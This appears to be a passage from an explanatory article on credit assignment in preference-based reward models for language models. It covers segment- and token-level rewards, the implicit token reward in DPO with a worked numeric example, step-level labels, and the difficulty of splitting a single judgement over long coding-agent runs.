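| Before this training | 18.9 | 25.1 |
| Whole answer | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 |
| Segment, with a whole-answer reward model | 14.4 | 11.1 |

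Smaller units don't automatically help, since single tokens did worse than whole answers on Arena-Hard. In the last row, the team used an ordinary whole-answer model to reward the segments, and the language model ended up worse than before training. This result suggests that asking a reward model to score incomplete text can do harm. It doesn't directly contradict RED, which uses the changes between scores. Adding up the scores themselves would count the early part of an answer many times.

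Yin and colleagues show coloured examples as evidence that their model puts rewards in the right places. In one, it gives low rewards to sentences that repeat earlier ones, while a token-level model still rewards parts of the repetition. The examples are plausible but few, like those of the Preference Transformer's attention spikes.

### Token rewards without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to a reference model and lowers that of rejected ones. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that this also defines a reward for every token:

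$$\hat r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose β is 1 and training changed the probabilities of the three words as follows.

| | Slow | but | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability after training | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Implicit reward | −0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |

DPO adds up these token rewards for each answer and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each sum again weights all tokens equally, so a label pushes every token in the preferred answer with the same force, β(1 − *P*), where *P* is the predicted probability of the person's choice. Any opening words that the two answers share cancel out. After the first different word, the answers never share a state again, because the state contains everything written so far. Two visits to the corridor could cancel in the maze, but in text any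 such cancellation depends on whether the network treats different contexts as similar.

The implicit reward needs careful interpretation. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the best policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

where *V*\* is the best return that the model can expect from that point, including the penalty for drifting. This is the true reward after potential shaping with *V*\* as the potential, just as in the regret model. A score of 1.39 for "moving" may therefore mean that people value the word itself or that it improves what can follow.

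DPO can represent any token-level reward up to potential shaping, so its form allows the correct split of credit among tokens. But this doesn't guarantee that DPO will learn that split from comparisons of whole answers. *TGDPO* (2025) therefore replaces the objective for the whole answer with a series of objectives for single tokens, so that it can use token-level rewards, which must come from another source.

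### Labels on phrases and reasoning steps

People can also judge the parts of an answer directly. Annotators in work by Wu et al. and Lightman et al. labelled stretches of text or steps of reasoning, and Cao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such labels lead to better results than judgements of whole answers. However, these labels cost more to collect. Yin and colleagues add that there is a fairly clear standard for judging the steps of a calculation, but it is often unclear how to judge one phrase in a summary or a conversation.

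Labels on reasoning steps also differ from marks on decisive moments because they record whether each step is correct, not whether it explains a person's preference. Suppose two solutions to a maths problem are both correct, and a person prefers the shorter one. Every step gets a good label, so the labels don't explain the choice. In another pair, an annotator who checks each line may find an error that the person comparing the solutions missed. The label on that line then explains the preference poorly but is a better signal for training a model to reason.

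### What carries over from robots and games?

With language models too, explaining a reward model's score is not the same as explaining a person's choice. Suppose people rejected answers because they gave false dates, but the reward model learned to score those answers low because they were short. Even a perfectly accurate breakdown of the score would attribute it to length rather than the false date.

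Other difficulties are milder in text. The Preference Transformer's reward could depend on earlier events that weren't in its agent's input, but a language model's input includes the whole text so far. Adding a constant to every whole-answer score is also harmless, because long and short answers gain the same amount.

Text is also easier to alter than a recording of a robot. A researcher can delete the word "Slow" from the review without simulating the rest of a movement, and ask other people to compare the answers again. The researcher can also have the model write many different endings from any token and compare their average scores with those for another token. Cao and colleagues call this kind of sampling the ideal way to score part of an answer, but use blanks because they are more practical. Yin and colleagues say that estimates from repeated continuations are noisy and take a lot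 of computation.

### Long agent runs

These advantages shrink when a language model works as an agent. A coding agent may open dozens of files, change several and run tests before a person judges the result, so one judgement covers hundreds of actions. In the experiments on SCAR, by contrast, replies had at most 256 tokens, and the other methods also learned from single answers to a prompt.

Chan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of length. They made their small model write film reviews of four different lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As the reviews grew longer, training with only a final reward became less stable, and more runs failed. Training with token-level rewards stayed stable, even when the reward was split equally among the tokens. They didn't tune the settings for each length, so better settings might have made training with only a final reward stable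 too. The result still suggests that spreading out the reward can help with long outputs, even without knowing which actions mattered.

Better splits of the score are harder to obtain. Suppose the agent finds the cause of a bug at step 40 and breaks something else at step 180, and a person rejects the result. If the score is negative, splitting it by attention penalises both steps. RED could reward step 40 and penalise step 180, but only if its reward model can judge half-finished work. Shapley values would require scoring runs with some actions removed, but later actions may make no sense without them. SCAR's approximation would also need about 2,500 times as many scores for 500 units as for 10.

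An agent's next state also depends on more than its own action. If a test sometimes passes by chance, the reward model's score may jump when the result arrives, and RED would credit whatever the agent had just done. Potential shaping still preserves the best policy, but the credit for that single run is misleading. A critic trained on many runs can average out this randomness. Repeating the run from the same point would also help, if the researcher can restore the files and everything else the agent has changed.

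People could instead mark where a run went wrong, as they did for the recordings of robots assembling a model aeroplane. A reader who knows that the finished program crashes can trace the crash back through the log to the change that caused it. But if a run fails because the agent never ran the tests, there is no step to mark.
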